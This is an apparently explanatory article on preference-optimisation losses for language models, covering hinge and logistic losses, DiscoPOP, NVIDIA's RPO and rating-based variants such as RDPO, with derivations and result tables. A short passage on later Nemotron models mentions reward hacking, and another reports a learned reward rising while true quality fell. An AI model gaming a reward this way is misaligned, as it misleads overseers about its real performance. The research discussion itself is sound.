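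Every pair now starts at Δ = 0, at the same distance from the kink. The drawback, as with IPO's fixed target, is that a pair can stop contributing to the gradient while the rejected response is still more likely than the chosen one. With a margin of 1, the pair that starts at log-probabilities of −40 (chosen) and −34 (rejected) stops contributing when the rejected response is still about 150 times as likely.

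### What an optimiser does at a kink

Gradient descent needs a slope, and at the kink the hinge has none. Convex analysis supplies a substitute. A number $g$ is a subgradient of a convex function $f$ at $z$ if the line through that point with slope $g$ never rises above the graph:

$$f(u)\ge f(z)+g\,(u-z)\quad\text{for all }u.$$

At the kink of $\max(0,1-z)$, every number from −1 to 0 is a valid subgradient, and software uses one of them by convention. The choice seldom matters, because Δ is a sum over the tokens of two responses and rarely equals 1/β exactly. Training also averages gradients over a batch, so when one pair in a batch of 32 crosses the kink, only that pair's share of the gradient changes. Many neural networks contain thousands of units of the form max(0, x), which have the same kind of kink, and they train well.

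In theory, a kink causes problems when the minimum lies on it. If 80% of raters prefer one response, the expected hinge loss has a slope of −0.6β just below the kink and +0.2β just above it. Plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate then steps back and forth across the kink, because the slope does not shrink near the minimum. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training makes these steps smaller. Smooth losses have an advantage under plain gradient descent, but Adam reduces it by scaling up small gradients.

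A smooth loss can also nearly have a corner. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) describes DPO as a smooth approximation to a hinge with its corner at Δ = 0, and a larger β makes the corner sharper. At β = 0.1, the DPO slope falls from 90% to 10% of its maximum as Δ goes from −22 to 22. At β = 5, the same fall happens between −0.44 and 0.44, so an update that moves Δ by 1 can skip that range entirely.

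### Choosing the margin

The hinge loss's constant slope before the kink and zero slope after it matter more than the kink itself, because they mean that only pairs with margins below the kink contribute to the gradient at any moment.

With a small margin, most pairs soon stop contributing to the gradient. If the margin is 1 and responses are 100 tokens long, a pair stops contributing once the average log-probability per token has risen by 0.005 for the preferred response and fallen by 0.005 for the rejected one. When 90% of pairs have reached this point, only about three in a batch of 32 still contribute, and the relative noise in the gradient is roughly three times what it was with all 32. Adam scales up the smaller gradient along with its noise. In SLiC-HF, the likelihood term then dominates, and training turns back into supervised fine-tuning.

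With a very large margin, the hinge loss never reaches zero in practice. A margin of 200 would require log-probabilities to shift by an average of 1 per token in each direction. A chosen response with a log-probability of −40 can rise by at most 40, so the rejected response would have to fall by at least 160. The loss therefore stays on its straight section and pushes every pair equally hard, however well ordered the pair already is. Nothing in the loss then keeps the model near the reference, so the number of training steps becomes the main control on how far the model moves. Since β only scales the gradient on this section, β = 0.005 and β = 0.001 would train almost identically under Adam.

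Liu and colleagues tried β values of 0.005, 0.05 and 0.5 in the loss on the Reddit data, and 0.05 gave the best win rate. For a normalised hinge, these values correspond to margins of 200, 20 and 2. Because the values are tenfold apart, the sweep shows only roughly which values work well. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* notes that the margin can also vary with the prompt, through the difference in score or rank between the two responses.

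### Hinge, logistic and squared losses compared

Liu and colleagues also compared three losses on T5-large (770 million parameters), with β fixed at 0.05 unless stated otherwise. The tasks were Reddit summarisation and helpful dialogue. The preference pairs came from the human comparisons, from samples of the fine-tuned model, or from samples filtered by statistical rejection to resemble those of the optimal policy. The table gives the percentage of cases where PaLM 2-L, a larger model acting as judge, chose the trained model's output over the text used for supervised fine-tuning.

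| Task and source of pairs | Logistic | Normalised hinge | Original hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, human comparisons | 67.7 | 66.6 | 60.5 |
| Summaries, model samples | 69.0 | 68.5 | 67.3 |
| Summaries, rejection sampling | 71.9 | 70.8 | 69.3 |
| Dialogue, human comparisons | 24.0 | 22.9 | 15.7 |
| Dialogue, model samples | 39.6 | 36.0 | 30.7 |
| Dialogue, rejection sampling | 41.0 | 38.6 | 32.6 |

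The logistic loss beats the normalised hinge in every row, by 0.6 to 3.6 points. The two hinge losses have the same kind of kink but differ by 1.1 to 7.2 points, so normalisation mattered more than smoothness. The source of the pairs mattered even more, accounting for 17 points on dialogue under the logistic loss. With rejection sampling, human raters scored models trained with the logistic loss slightly higher than those trained with the normalised hinge on summaries (4.02 against 3.97 out of 5), but lower on dialogue (3.37 against 3.60). Liu and colleagues conclude that the two losses perform similarly.

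In 2024, Tang and colleagues swept β separately for six losses, which avoided the bias of using a single shared value. They again used T5 models on summarisation. An 11-billion-parameter preference model both relabelled the training pairs and judged the results, so training and evaluation used the same preferences. Each run lasted 20,000 steps, with an evaluation every 2,000. As the policy moved away from the reference, its win rate rose and then fell. All six losses peaked at similar win rates and KL divergences, but the squared loss peaked at a β of about 1 and the logistic and hinge losses at about 10.

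A hinge loss with β = 10 has a margin of only 0.1, so most pairs would stop contributing gradient almost immediately. Yet this β was close to the best setting for the hinge loss. Losing their gradient is therefore not a problem in itself, since it also protects the model from over-optimisation.

In later tests on 7-billion-parameter models, neither the hinge loss nor DPO was consistently better. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, trained a Gemma model with several losses, using the hyperparameters of an existing DPO recipe. On MT-Bench, a dialogue benchmark scored out of 10, the normalised hinge got 7.88 and DPO 7.89. On Reddit posts, summaries from the hinge-trained model beat the human-preferred ones 83% of the time, and those from the DPO-trained model did so 88% of the time. After a correction for length,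 the figures were 63% and 83%, which suggests that much of the hinge's win rate came from longer summaries. In the Cal-DPO tests on school mathematics, by contrast, SLiC beat DPO by 12 points.

### A kink inside the DPO loss

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in their 2024 paper on the Smaug models, uses a kink to stop the chosen response from losing likelihood. With $a$ for the chosen response's log-ratio to the reference model, the loss is

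$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta-\lambda\max(0,-a)\big]\Big).$$

The penalty is zero while the chosen response is at least as likely as it was under the reference model. If the chosen response becomes less likely than that, it gets 1 + λ times the weight of the rejected one, where λ is a new hyperparameter that sets the strength of the penalty.

In the pair of gradients used earlier to explain falling likelihoods, the chosen response's likelihood rises only if its weight is more than 1.2 times the other's, so λ must exceed 0.2. With such a λ, the penalty pushes that likelihood up when $a<0$, and the equal weights let it drift down again when $a>0$. Training therefore holds it near the kink at $a=0$ while the rejected response's likelihood continues to fall. The slope jumps where the method's behaviour needs to change. Every pair also starts on this kink, since $a=0$ before the first update.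 Having to choose λ as well as β is what makes the method harder to tune.

### DiscoPOP: smooth but not convex

Lu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write new preference losses as code. They trained a model with each one, reported its MT-Bench score back to GPT-4 and asked for another, through about 100 candidates. The loss they singled out, DiscoPOP, blends the logistic and exponential losses. With $z=\beta\Delta$ and τ = 0.05, it is

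$$f(z)=\big(1-\sigma(z/\tau)\big)\log(1+e^{-z})+\sigma(z/\tau)\,e^{-z}.$$

The DiscoPOP loss is almost the logistic loss for clearly negative $z$ and almost the exponential loss for clearly positive $z$. The exponential is higher, so the loss rises as it switches between them around $z=0$, creating a local minimum at $z\approx-0.12$ and a peak at $z\approx0.07$. At $z=0$, where training starts, the slope is about +0.78, which violates Tang and colleagues' condition that a preference loss must be decreasing there. DiscoPOP still counts as smooth, but its curvature reaches about 13 in magnitude, compared with a maximum of 0.25 for the logistic loss.

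The values of Δ at the minimum and the peak depend on β. Lu and colleagues varied β while training GPT-2, a small older model, to write positive film reviews.

| β | Local minimum at Δ | Peak at Δ | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −12 | 7.2 | stuck on mostly negative reviews |
| 0.05 | −2.4 | 1.4 | trained well, slightly ahead of DPO |
| 1 | −0.12 | 0.07 | trained, with lower reward and more drift |
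| 5 | −0.024 | 0.014 | loss spiked, then the model collapsed |

Lu and colleagues suspect that the β = 0.01 run was caught in the local minimum, which fits the long climb from 0 to 7.2. At β = 0.05 the peak is close enough for updates from other pairs to carry a pair over it. They attribute the collapse, which also occurred at β = 2.5, to a large gradient in the non-convex part and suggest gradient clipping. Both explanations are hypotheses about the hump, which a convex loss cannot have. Even so, DiscoPOP trained at every β they plotted from 0.025 to 1, a fortyfold range.

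The search may explain the failures outside that range. It kept β at 0.05 and, as *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) notes, optimised the loss directly on the final task, so it did not select for losses that also work at other values of β.

### Losses with and without a kink

PADLL, another loss from the same search, multiplies the DPO loss by 0.9 when Δ is zero or positive and by 0.45 when it is negative. Unlike a hinge, it has a jump in value, from 0.31 to 0.62 at Δ = 0, where every pair starts. Gradient descent uses only the slopes on either side, so the jump has no direct effect, and the formula just halves the weight of wrongly ordered pairs. PADLL had the highest raw win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of single-turn answers, at 14.1% compared with DPO's 11.2%. The standard errors are about 1 point, so this is modest evidence of an advantage,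 but it shows that a loss can have a jump and still train well.

Tang and colleagues provide the most direct test of the kink, since their six losses include the truncated quadratic, $(\max(0,1-\beta\Delta))^2$. It has the same flat region as the hinge, but its slope shrinks to zero at the margin, so it has no kink. In the experiment with the 11-billion-parameter judge, the best β was about 1 for this loss and about 10 for the hinge, but the peak win rates were similar.

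Tang and colleagues also trained on the original human labels and had PaLM 2 judge 2,000 summaries. Almost all the losses did best with β between 0.1 and 1, and all of them got worse quickly when β became too large. On this evidence, the hinge loss works well over about as wide a range of β as the smooth losses. Changing the labels and judge moved the hinge's best β from about 10 to between 0.1 and 1, a shift as large as any difference between losses. They conclude that choosing the right β matters more than choosing the loss. These results cover only summarisation with models of fewer than a billion parameters, but they provide no evidence that the kink makes the hinge harder to tune.

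## Reward-aware Preference Optimization and the claim that its loss is not smooth

According to a published claim, the loss used in Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO) is hard to tune because it is not smooth. NVIDIA introduced RPO in 2024 to train its language model Nemotron-4 340B. DPO trains a model only on which of two responses is better, while RPO also uses a numerical estimate of how much better it is.

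### Why NVIDIA wanted ratings

According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), over 98% of the data for supervised and preference fine-tuning was synthetic. Language models generated the responses, and a reward model ranked the responses in most pairs. This reward model predicts five scores, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and their weighted sum is the overall rating. Most pairs therefore already had a rating gap, but DPO used only its sign.

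NVIDIA first ran DPO and found that the likelihoods of both the chosen and rejected responses fell as the gap between them grew. Long runs also tended to raise some benchmark scores while lowering others. One remedy was an extra loss term that rewards the likelihood of the chosen response. RPO was another, based on a different diagnosis. Some rejected responses were only slightly worse than the chosen ones, while others were far worse. DPO tries to widen the gap in both cases, so the model unlearns rejected responses that were nearly as good as the chosen ones.

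### From a rating gap to a loss

In this section, $a$ stands for the implicit reward gap βΔ, and $b$ for the scaled rating gap, which is the rating gap multiplied by a hyperparameter η. RPO minimises a distance between $a$ and $b$. NVIDIA's version turns both numbers into probabilities with the function σ and takes the KL divergence from the rating's probability to the policy's:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\sigma(b)\,\|\,\sigma(a)\big)=\sigma(b)\log\frac{\sigma(b)}{\sigma(a)}+\sigma(-b)\log\frac{\sigma(-b)}{\sigma(-a)}.$$

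The loss is zero when $a=b$, so the target for the log-ratio gap is Δ = b/β. Only the terms $-\sigma(b)\log\sigma(a)$ and $-\sigma(-b)\log\sigma(-a)$ depend on the policy. The derivative of $\log\sigma(a)$ is $\sigma(-a)$ and that of $\log\sigma(-a)$ is $-\sigma(a)$, which gives the slope

$$-\sigma(b)\,\sigma(-a)+\sigma(-b)\,\sigma(a)=\sigma(a)-\sigma(b).$$

Since $\log\sigma(-a)=\log\sigma(a)-a$, the same loss has a simpler form:

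$$-\log\sigma(a)+\sigma(-b)\,a+\text{constant}.$$

This loss is the DPO loss plus a straight line. The line's slope, σ(−b), offsets part of DPO's push to widen the gap. If the two ratings are equal, the slope is ½, which exactly cancels DPO's slope at the start of training, so the pair stays where it is. If the rating gap is very large, the line is almost flat. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that an infinite rating gap gives DPO exactly.

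The ratings thus replace repeated human votes, with σ(b) as the share of raters who prefer the chosen response. A pair with $b=1.39$ has the same finite target as a pair on which 80% of raters agree. However, RPO uses only the difference between the ratings, so two poor responses have the same target as two good ones whose ratings differ by the same amount.

### How NVIDIA trained with it

RPO started from the DPO-trained model, which also served as the reference. NVIDIA used 300,000 preference pairs, compared with 160,000 for DPO, and filtered the chosen responses less strictly. It fixed η at 1 and the learning rate at 3 × 10⁻⁷, searched for β between 0.001 and 1, and kept a likelihood term with a weight of 10⁻⁵. It then repeated RPO twice, each time using the latest model as both starting point and reference. The gap on every pair therefore started each round at zero, and the model could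 move further from the DPO checkpoint than a single round's targets would allow.

| Benchmark | After DPO | RPO, round 1 | RPO, round 2 | RPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (dialogue, out of 10) | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| MMLU (general knowledge, %) | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics, %) | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval (programming, %) | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
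| IFEval (following instructions, %) | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

The final model beats the DPO checkpoint on every benchmark, although programming scores dipped in the second round and dialogue scores in the third. The largest gain, 16.5 points on IFEval, came in the first round. That round changed the data, the filter and the weight of the likelihood term as well as the loss, and the table has no DPO run on the same 300,000 pairs. Further rounds help DPO too. When Sun and colleagues ran three rounds of DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model, the win rate against the starting model on the AlpacaEval prompts rose from 68.6% to 81.2% and then 84.5%. The Nemotron-4 results therefore show that RPO can work at a very large scale, but they do not separate the effect of the loss from that of new data and further training.

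They also show little about tunability. NVIDIA searched values of β across a thousandfold range, but the report gives neither the chosen value nor the scores for the others.

### Later Nemotron models

NVIDIA still used RPO in 2025. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes two rounds of it on LN-Super, a model with 49 billion parameters. The training was online, so the model generated new responses during training and a reward model rated them. LN-Super's score on Arena Hard, a test of difficult user requests, rose from 69.1 to 88.1. The smaller LN-Nano also had two rounds, but on responses generated beforehand.

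LN-Super used β = 0.00001 and η = 3, while LN-Nano used a β 3,000 times as large, 0.03. At LN-Super's β, a log-ratio gap of 100 gives an implicit reward gap of 0.001. With the Nemotron-4 distance, the slope in $a$ would then stay at almost exactly ½ − σ(b) however far the model moved, so the loss would be almost linear in $a$. The ratings would fix the weight of each pair, as in the original logistic loss at Δ = 0, and the length of training would limit how far the model moved.

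By the end of 2025 the recipe had changed. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. Its reward model is a language model that reasons before it judges. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) follows a similar recipe for human preferences and compares every pair of responses to a prompt. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a move from training in separate stages to training on all tasks at once, which NVIDIA found more stable and less prone to reward hacking, where a model earns high scores without being better. This finding supports changing the training schedule but has no bearing on whether RPO's loss is smooth.

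### The claim and the evidence for it

In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose other losses that use ratings and compare them with RPO. They object that RPO lacks the performance guarantees of their own methods and, "more importantly", that it is "difficult to tune due to the non-smoothness of its loss function". They repeat the objection in an appendix, but in the same sentence they call RPO effective in practice and say their own implementation confirms this.

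None of the reported experiments measures how hard RPO is to tune. The appendix reports tuning results only for two new methods, covering five values of one hyperparameter for each on Zephyr-7B and a further sweep for one of them on a much smaller model, SmolLM2-1.7B.

The settings for the main comparison do not support the claim either. Most methods ran with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and Viano and colleagues list two exceptions, neither of which is RPO. Distilled DPO, which fits the rating gap with a squared loss, needed a learning rate ten times lower. IPO, which also uses a squared loss, needed the same lower rate, a β of 0.8 and a correction for length. Squared losses are smooth. For the SmolLM2 family, they retuned all the existing methods because the best settings had changed for each, and RPO was among the best performers at the smallest size. They may well have had trouble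 with RPO that they did not document, but the paper reports no runs that would show its extent or cause.

### Checking the formula

NVIDIA's formula rules out the stated cause, a lack of smoothness. The RPO loss is the DPO loss plus a term linear in $a$, so both have the same second derivative in $a$, σ(a)σ(−a). This is always between 0 and ¼, so the RPO loss is smooth and convex.

If the shape of RPO's loss made it non-smooth, DPO and RDPO would be non-smooth too. RDPO, the main method that Viano and colleagues propose, uses a logistic loss shifted sideways by the rating gap, which leaves its maximum curvature unchanged. The training problem can still be irregular in the network's weights, but that applies equally to all three methods.

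Viano and colleagues also tried a version of RDPO that does have kinks. To match an assumption in their proof, they added a penalty that is zero inside a permitted range and rises linearly outside it. Results improved slightly on two base models and got slightly worse on the third.

### The other direction of the divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric, and Viano and colleagues write RPO with its two arguments in the opposite order, as KL(σ(a)‖σ(b)). To find the slope of this policy-first form, let $p=\sigma(a)$ and $q=\sigma(b)$. The derivative of the divergence with respect to $p$ is

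$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}=a-b,$$

because the log-odds undo the function σ. Multiplying by the derivative of $p$ with respect to $a$, which is σ(a)σ(−a), gives the slope

$$\sigma(a)\,\sigma(-a)\,(a-b).$$

The next table compares the two forms and the squared distance ½(a − b)² for a pair whose scaled rating gap is $b=4$. All slopes are with respect to $a$. Multiplying them by β gives the slopes in Δ.

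| Distance, $b=4$ | Slope | $a=-6$ | $a=0$ | $a=4$ | $a=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating first (NVIDIA) | $\sigma(a)-\sigma(b)$ | −0.98 | −0.48 | 0 | +0.018 |
| Policy first | $\sigma(a)\sigma(-a)(a-b)$ | −0.025 | −1 | 0 | +0.0003 |
| Squared | $a-b$ | −10 | −4 | 0 | +6 |

A badly ordered pair produces a gradient about twice as large as a new pair's under the rating-first form, but only one fortieth as large under the policy-first form, so the pair that the model has most wrong has almost no influence there. This happens because the factor σ(a)σ(−a) shrinks exponentially as $a$ becomes more negative, while the distance to the target grows only linearly.

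The policy-first form is still smooth: at $b=4$ its curvature stays between about −0.39 and 0.48. But it is not convex, because the curvature is negative below $a\approx-0.46$ and above $a\approx5.0$. Every pair starts at $a=0$, inside the convex part, where the slope is −b/4. At β = 0.1 the lower boundary corresponds to Δ = −4.6, and updates from other pairs could push Δ that low for a long response. Below that boundary, the gradient that would correct the pair shrinks as Δ falls further.

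NVIDIA's report gives the rating-first formula, and Sun and colleagues, also at NVIDIA, confirm that the original RPO used this direction, which they call the backward KL divergence. The formula in Viano and colleagues' paper also omits β and η, so it may be only shorthand. If their code followed it literally, they tested a different loss. That loss is not convex, which could plausibly have made training less predictable, but "non-smooth" would still be the wrong word for the problem.

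### What changing the distance did

Sun and colleagues let the distance in RPO vary and recover several known methods. The squared distance with $b$ fixed at ½ gives IPO, up to a constant factor. The backward KL divergence with a fixed finite $b$ gives conservative DPO, which assumes that a constant share of labels is wrong.

To compare distances, they used the Nemotron-4 reward model both to rate the training responses and to judge the final models, which removes any mismatch between the training signal and the test. They started from two supervised fine-tuned Llama 3 models. For each of 120,000 prompts, the starting model wrote several responses. The highest-rated one was used as the chosen response and a random one as the rejected response. For two methods in the table below, the model instead generated four responses per prompt during training. The figures are win rates against the starting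 model on held-out prompts from the same source.

| Method | Responses | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | fixed dataset | 70.5 | 81.7 |
| RPO, backward KL | fixed dataset | 69.1 | 78.7 |
| RPO, squared | fixed dataset | 63.3 | 72.1 |
| RPO, backward KL | generated in training | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| RPO, squared | generated in training | 77.9 | 78.5 |

On the fixed dataset, the squared distance did about 6 points worse than the KL divergence at both model sizes. Each small-model result comes from three runs, with a 95% interval of about ±1.5 points, and each large-model result comes from a single run. RPO with the KL divergence did about as well as DPO on the small model and 3 points worse on the large one, so even accurate ratings brought no clear benefit in this test.

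The difference in stability was larger when the model generated its own responses. Several runs of the large model with the squared distance crashed, while all runs with the KL divergence improved steadily. In this setting, the squared-distance version is equivalent to RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), a standard reinforcement-learning method that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others.

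The size of the slope is a more likely explanation than smoothness or convexity for why one distance crashed and the other did not, since both are smooth and convex in $a$. Under the KL divergence, each pair's slope is at most 1 in magnitude, whatever its rating, whereas under the squared distance the slope grows in proportion to the error. Sun and colleagues likewise note that converting rewards into probabilities normalises them, much as GRPO does by dividing by the spread of rewards in a group.

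The paper's experiments do not show which direction of the KL divergence is better. An appendix lists the forward direction as an option but prints the backward formula for it, and the results include no runs with the forward direction.

### What else could make RPO hard to tune

The formulas suggest several possible causes of trouble with RPO that are unrelated to kinks. These are inferences, since neither Viano and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues tested any of them in isolation.

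The rating-first form saturates when rating gaps are large, so a large gap and a very large one have nearly the same effect on training. The target probability is 0.982 for $b=4$ and 0.9997 for $b=8$, so doubling the rating gap changes the slope at the start of training only from −0.48 to −0.50. By the time the pair with $b=8$ has reached $a=4$, half of its target, its slope is −0.018, less than 4% of its starting value.

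Saturation also weakens the protection against overfitting that NVIDIA wanted. When a pair with $b=4$ overshoots its target gap, the slope that pulls the gap back never exceeds 0.018, so the gap can drift well past the target. For a pair with $b=0.5$, the slope starts at −0.12 and can reach 0.38 once the gap overshoots. RPO therefore differs from DPO mainly on pairs with close ratings, which are also the pairs NVIDIA was worried about.

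η and the scale of the ratings determine where a pair falls between these two cases. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, DPO raised the small model's average rating by about 0.2 points. The following figures show how RPO would treat a pair with a rating gap of that size.

| η | Scaled rating gap $b$ | Target probability | Slope at $a=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.88 | −0.38 |
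| 100 | 20 | practically 1 | −0.50 |

At η = 1 the loss treats the pair as nearly a tie, and at η = 100 it is nearly the same as the DPO loss. A value of η that suits one reward model may therefore work poorly with another whose ratings are more spread out. Someone who replaced the reward model and kept the old η could easily conclude that RPO was hard to tune.

A large scale has a different effect on the policy-first form, whose maximum curvature grows roughly in proportion to $b$. At $b=40$ it reaches about 3.9, about 16 times the maximum for DPO. The loss remains smooth for any fixed range of ratings, but the bound on its curvature becomes much less useful. This is the closest either formula comes to the property that Viano and colleagues describe.

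RPO with the KL divergence also has one more hyperparameter than DPO. With the squared distance, raising η is equivalent to lowering β in proportion, apart from an overall factor that Adam largely cancels, so Sun and colleagues fixed η at 1 and tuned only β. With the KL divergence, β and η are inside separate sigmoids, so they tuned both. They searched η from 1 to 100 on the fixed dataset and from 10 to 30 with newly generated responses. They report results only for the best settings, which don't show how wide the range of good settings was.

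Poor ratings could also be mistaken for a tuning problem. When Sun and colleagues replaced the true judge with a reward model trained on the preference pairs, the large model's win rate under online RPO fell from 85.7% to 52.9%, barely better than with no preference training. The learned reward kept rising while the true reward fell. Better values of β or η may limit that damage, but they cannot supply information missing from the ratings.

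The link to DPO limits the risk of choosing a bad η. If the rating gaps all have the right sign, a large enough η turns RPO into DPO at the same β. A search over η that includes such a value should therefore find a setting about as good as DPO, though it requires extra runs.

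## Losses that use ratings: RDPO, ML-RDPO and their relatives

Viano and colleagues, who made the claim about RPO, propose three losses that use rating gaps in other ways. They start from an ambiguity in preference labels, which do not distinguish between two good responses, two poor ones, and one of each. Only the last case clearly calls for pushing the responses apart. Ideally a model would imitate two good responses and unlearn two poor ones. The rating gap, $G$, removes part of the ambiguity because it measures how much higher one response was rated than the other. It does not show whether both are good, and Viano and colleagues leave the use of individual ratings to future work.

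### Adding the rating to the reward

RDPO (ratings DPO) starts from the usual objective and adds the rating to the reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)+\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,\hat r(x,y)\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $r$ is the hidden reward behind the raters' choices, $\hat r$ is the numerical rating and $\beta_1$ is a new hyperparameter. The best policy again reweights the reference model:

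$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}+\frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\beta_1}\Big).$$

Solving for $r$ and subtracting the rejected response's reward from the chosen one's removes $Z(x)$, as in DPO, and leaves $\beta\Delta-\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}G$. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RDPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Delta-\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}G\Big).$$

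This is the DPO curve shifted right by $G/\beta_1$. With $\beta=\beta_1=0.1$, a pair with a rating gap of 3 must reach Δ = 30 before its slope flattens to −0.05, the slope that DPO gives every pair at the start. A pair with equal ratings gets the ordinary DPO loss.

The new hyperparameter $\beta_1$ represents how much we distrust the ratings. The shift is large when $\beta_1$ is small and vanishes as $\beta_1$ grows, which turns RDPO into DPO. Viano and colleagues suggest keeping $\beta$ at a standard DPO value such as 0.1 and choosing $\beta_1$ to get the desired ratio between the two.

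RDPO treats the shift as a minimum to exceed, whereas RPO treats the rating gap as a target to match. The RDPO slope is negative everywhere, so the loss keeps pushing Δ up after a pair has passed its shift, though more weakly as Δ grows. RDPO is therefore a weaker remedy for the problem that led NVIDIA to RPO, where a model unlearns good responses because a slightly better one exists. At Δ = 0, a tie has a slope of zero under RPO but −0.05 under RDPO. Every RDPO slope for a correctly rated pair at Δ = 0 lies between −0.05 and −0.1, so the ratings can at most double one pair's influence relative to another's. This ratio can be larger at higher Δ. At Δ = 30, the slope is −0.0047 for a tie and −0.05 for a pair with a gap of 3.

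Adding the rating also lets the policy move further from the reference model. If the ratings are accurate, $r$ and $\hat r$ differ by the same amount between any two responses, and the exponent in the formula for π* becomes $r\,(1/\beta+1/\beta_1)$. The ordinary objective has the same optimum when its β equals

$$\frac{\beta\beta_1}{\beta+\beta_1}.$$

With $\beta=\beta_1=0.1$ this is 0.05, so RDPO has the same target policy as DPO at half the $\beta$. This matters when comparing the two methods at $\beta=0.1$.

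RIPO (ratings IPO) applies the same shift to a squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RIPO}}=\Big(\beta\Delta-\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}G-\frac12\Big)^2.$$

The loss sets a target for Δ, which is 10G + 5 when $\beta=\beta_1=0.1$. Training lowers Δ for a pair that overshoots this target.

### Treating the rating as a noisy measurement

ML-RDPO (maximum-likelihood RDPO) comes from a statistical model of the data, which rests on two assumptions. Given the two responses, the rating gap follows a normal distribution around the true reward gap, with variance $\mathbb{V}$. Also given the two responses, the label and the rating gap are independent of each other. The probability of seeing both is then a product, and its logarithm is a sum of two terms, one for the label and one for the rating. Replacing the true reward gap by the implicit one, βΔ, and reversing the sign gives

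$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ML-RDPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)+\frac{(G-\beta\Delta)^2}{2\mathbb{V}}.$$

The first term is the DPO loss. The second penalises any mismatch between the implicit reward gap and the rating gap, and it has more weight when $\mathbb{V}$ is small, meaning the ratings are precise.

Because its loss is a sum, ML-RDPO can use pairs without ratings, which contribute only the first term. It can also learn from two separate datasets, one with labels and the other with ratings. RDPO cannot handle missing ratings this way because the rating is inside its logistic function. Viano and colleagues adapt it by fitting a rating model to the rated pairs by least squares and using its predictions for the unrated pairs. This reintroduces a separate reward model, which DPO was meant to avoid.

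The independence assumption fails on the data used in the experiments, which come from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored several responses to each prompt. The version used takes the highest-scoring response as the chosen one, so the ratings determine the label, and the label adds no further evidence. ML-RDPO would benefit more from human labels combined with separately collected ratings.

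### Other ways to use a rating

The rating term in ML-RDPO is the same as an existing method, Distilled DPO, apart from its weight. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) use the loss $(\beta\Delta-G)^2$ to train the policy so that its implicit reward gaps match those of an explicit reward model. This is called *distillation* because it copies the reward model's judgements into the policy. In the framework of Sun and colleagues, Distilled DPO is RPO with a squared distance and η = 1. Sun and colleagues found that the squared distance did about 6 points worse than the KL divergence on a fixed dataset, and this result is therefore relevant to Distilled DPO too.

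*Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) introduces DRDO, which, like ML-RDPO, combines a regression on reward differences with a separate term for the preference label. In DRDO, an "oracle" assigns the reward differences.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) propose an even closer relative of RDPO in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*. They observe that some preferences are much stronger than others, for instance when one response is toxic. Their method, ODPO, subtracts an offset from the implicit reward gap inside the logistic loss, and the offset grows with the strength of the preference. If the offset is proportional to the rating gap, the result is exactly the RDPO loss. RDPO's derivation and accompanying proofs are new. Viano and colleagues point to an earlier example in Llama 2, whose training used a few discrete margins inside a logistic loss.

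Margin matching preference optimisation (MMPO, 2024) converts the rating gap into a soft label, such as a probability of 0.88 that the chosen response is better, and trains on it with cross-entropy. The slope of the loss in βΔ is the model's probability minus this target, as in NVIDIA's version of RPO.

MaPPO (maximum a posteriori preference optimisation), which Lan and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes the balance between the two responses. As Viano and colleagues describe it, MaPPO is DPO with the β of the rejected response multiplied by the rating gap. Writing $u$ and $v$ for the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses to the reference model, so that Δ = u − v, the loss is

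$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta u-\beta G v\big).$$

The loss is the same as DPO when G = 1. At G = 0 the rejected response drops out of the loss, which then only raises the likelihood of the chosen one, so a near-tie no longer makes the model unlearn a good answer. In the earlier example of two similar responses, the chosen one became more likely and the rejected one less likely only if the chosen one had between 1.2 and 1.875 times the weight of the rejected one. Under MaPPO that means a rating gap between 0.53 and 0.83. A gap of 3 would give the rejected response three times the weight of the chosen one and lower the likelihood of both, so the method needs ratings on a scale where most gaps are below 1.

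The table collects the formulas. The offset in ODPO is written as $m(G)$.

| Method | Loss on one pair | Effect of the rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| RDPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta-\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}G)$ | moves the logistic curve |
| ODPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta-m(G))$ | moves the logistic curve |
| RIPO | $(\beta\Delta-\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}G-\frac12)^2$ | moves the target |
| Distilled DPO | $(\beta\Delta-G)^2$ | is the target |
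| ML-RDPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)+(\beta\Delta-G)^2/2\mathbb{V}$ | is the target of the second term |
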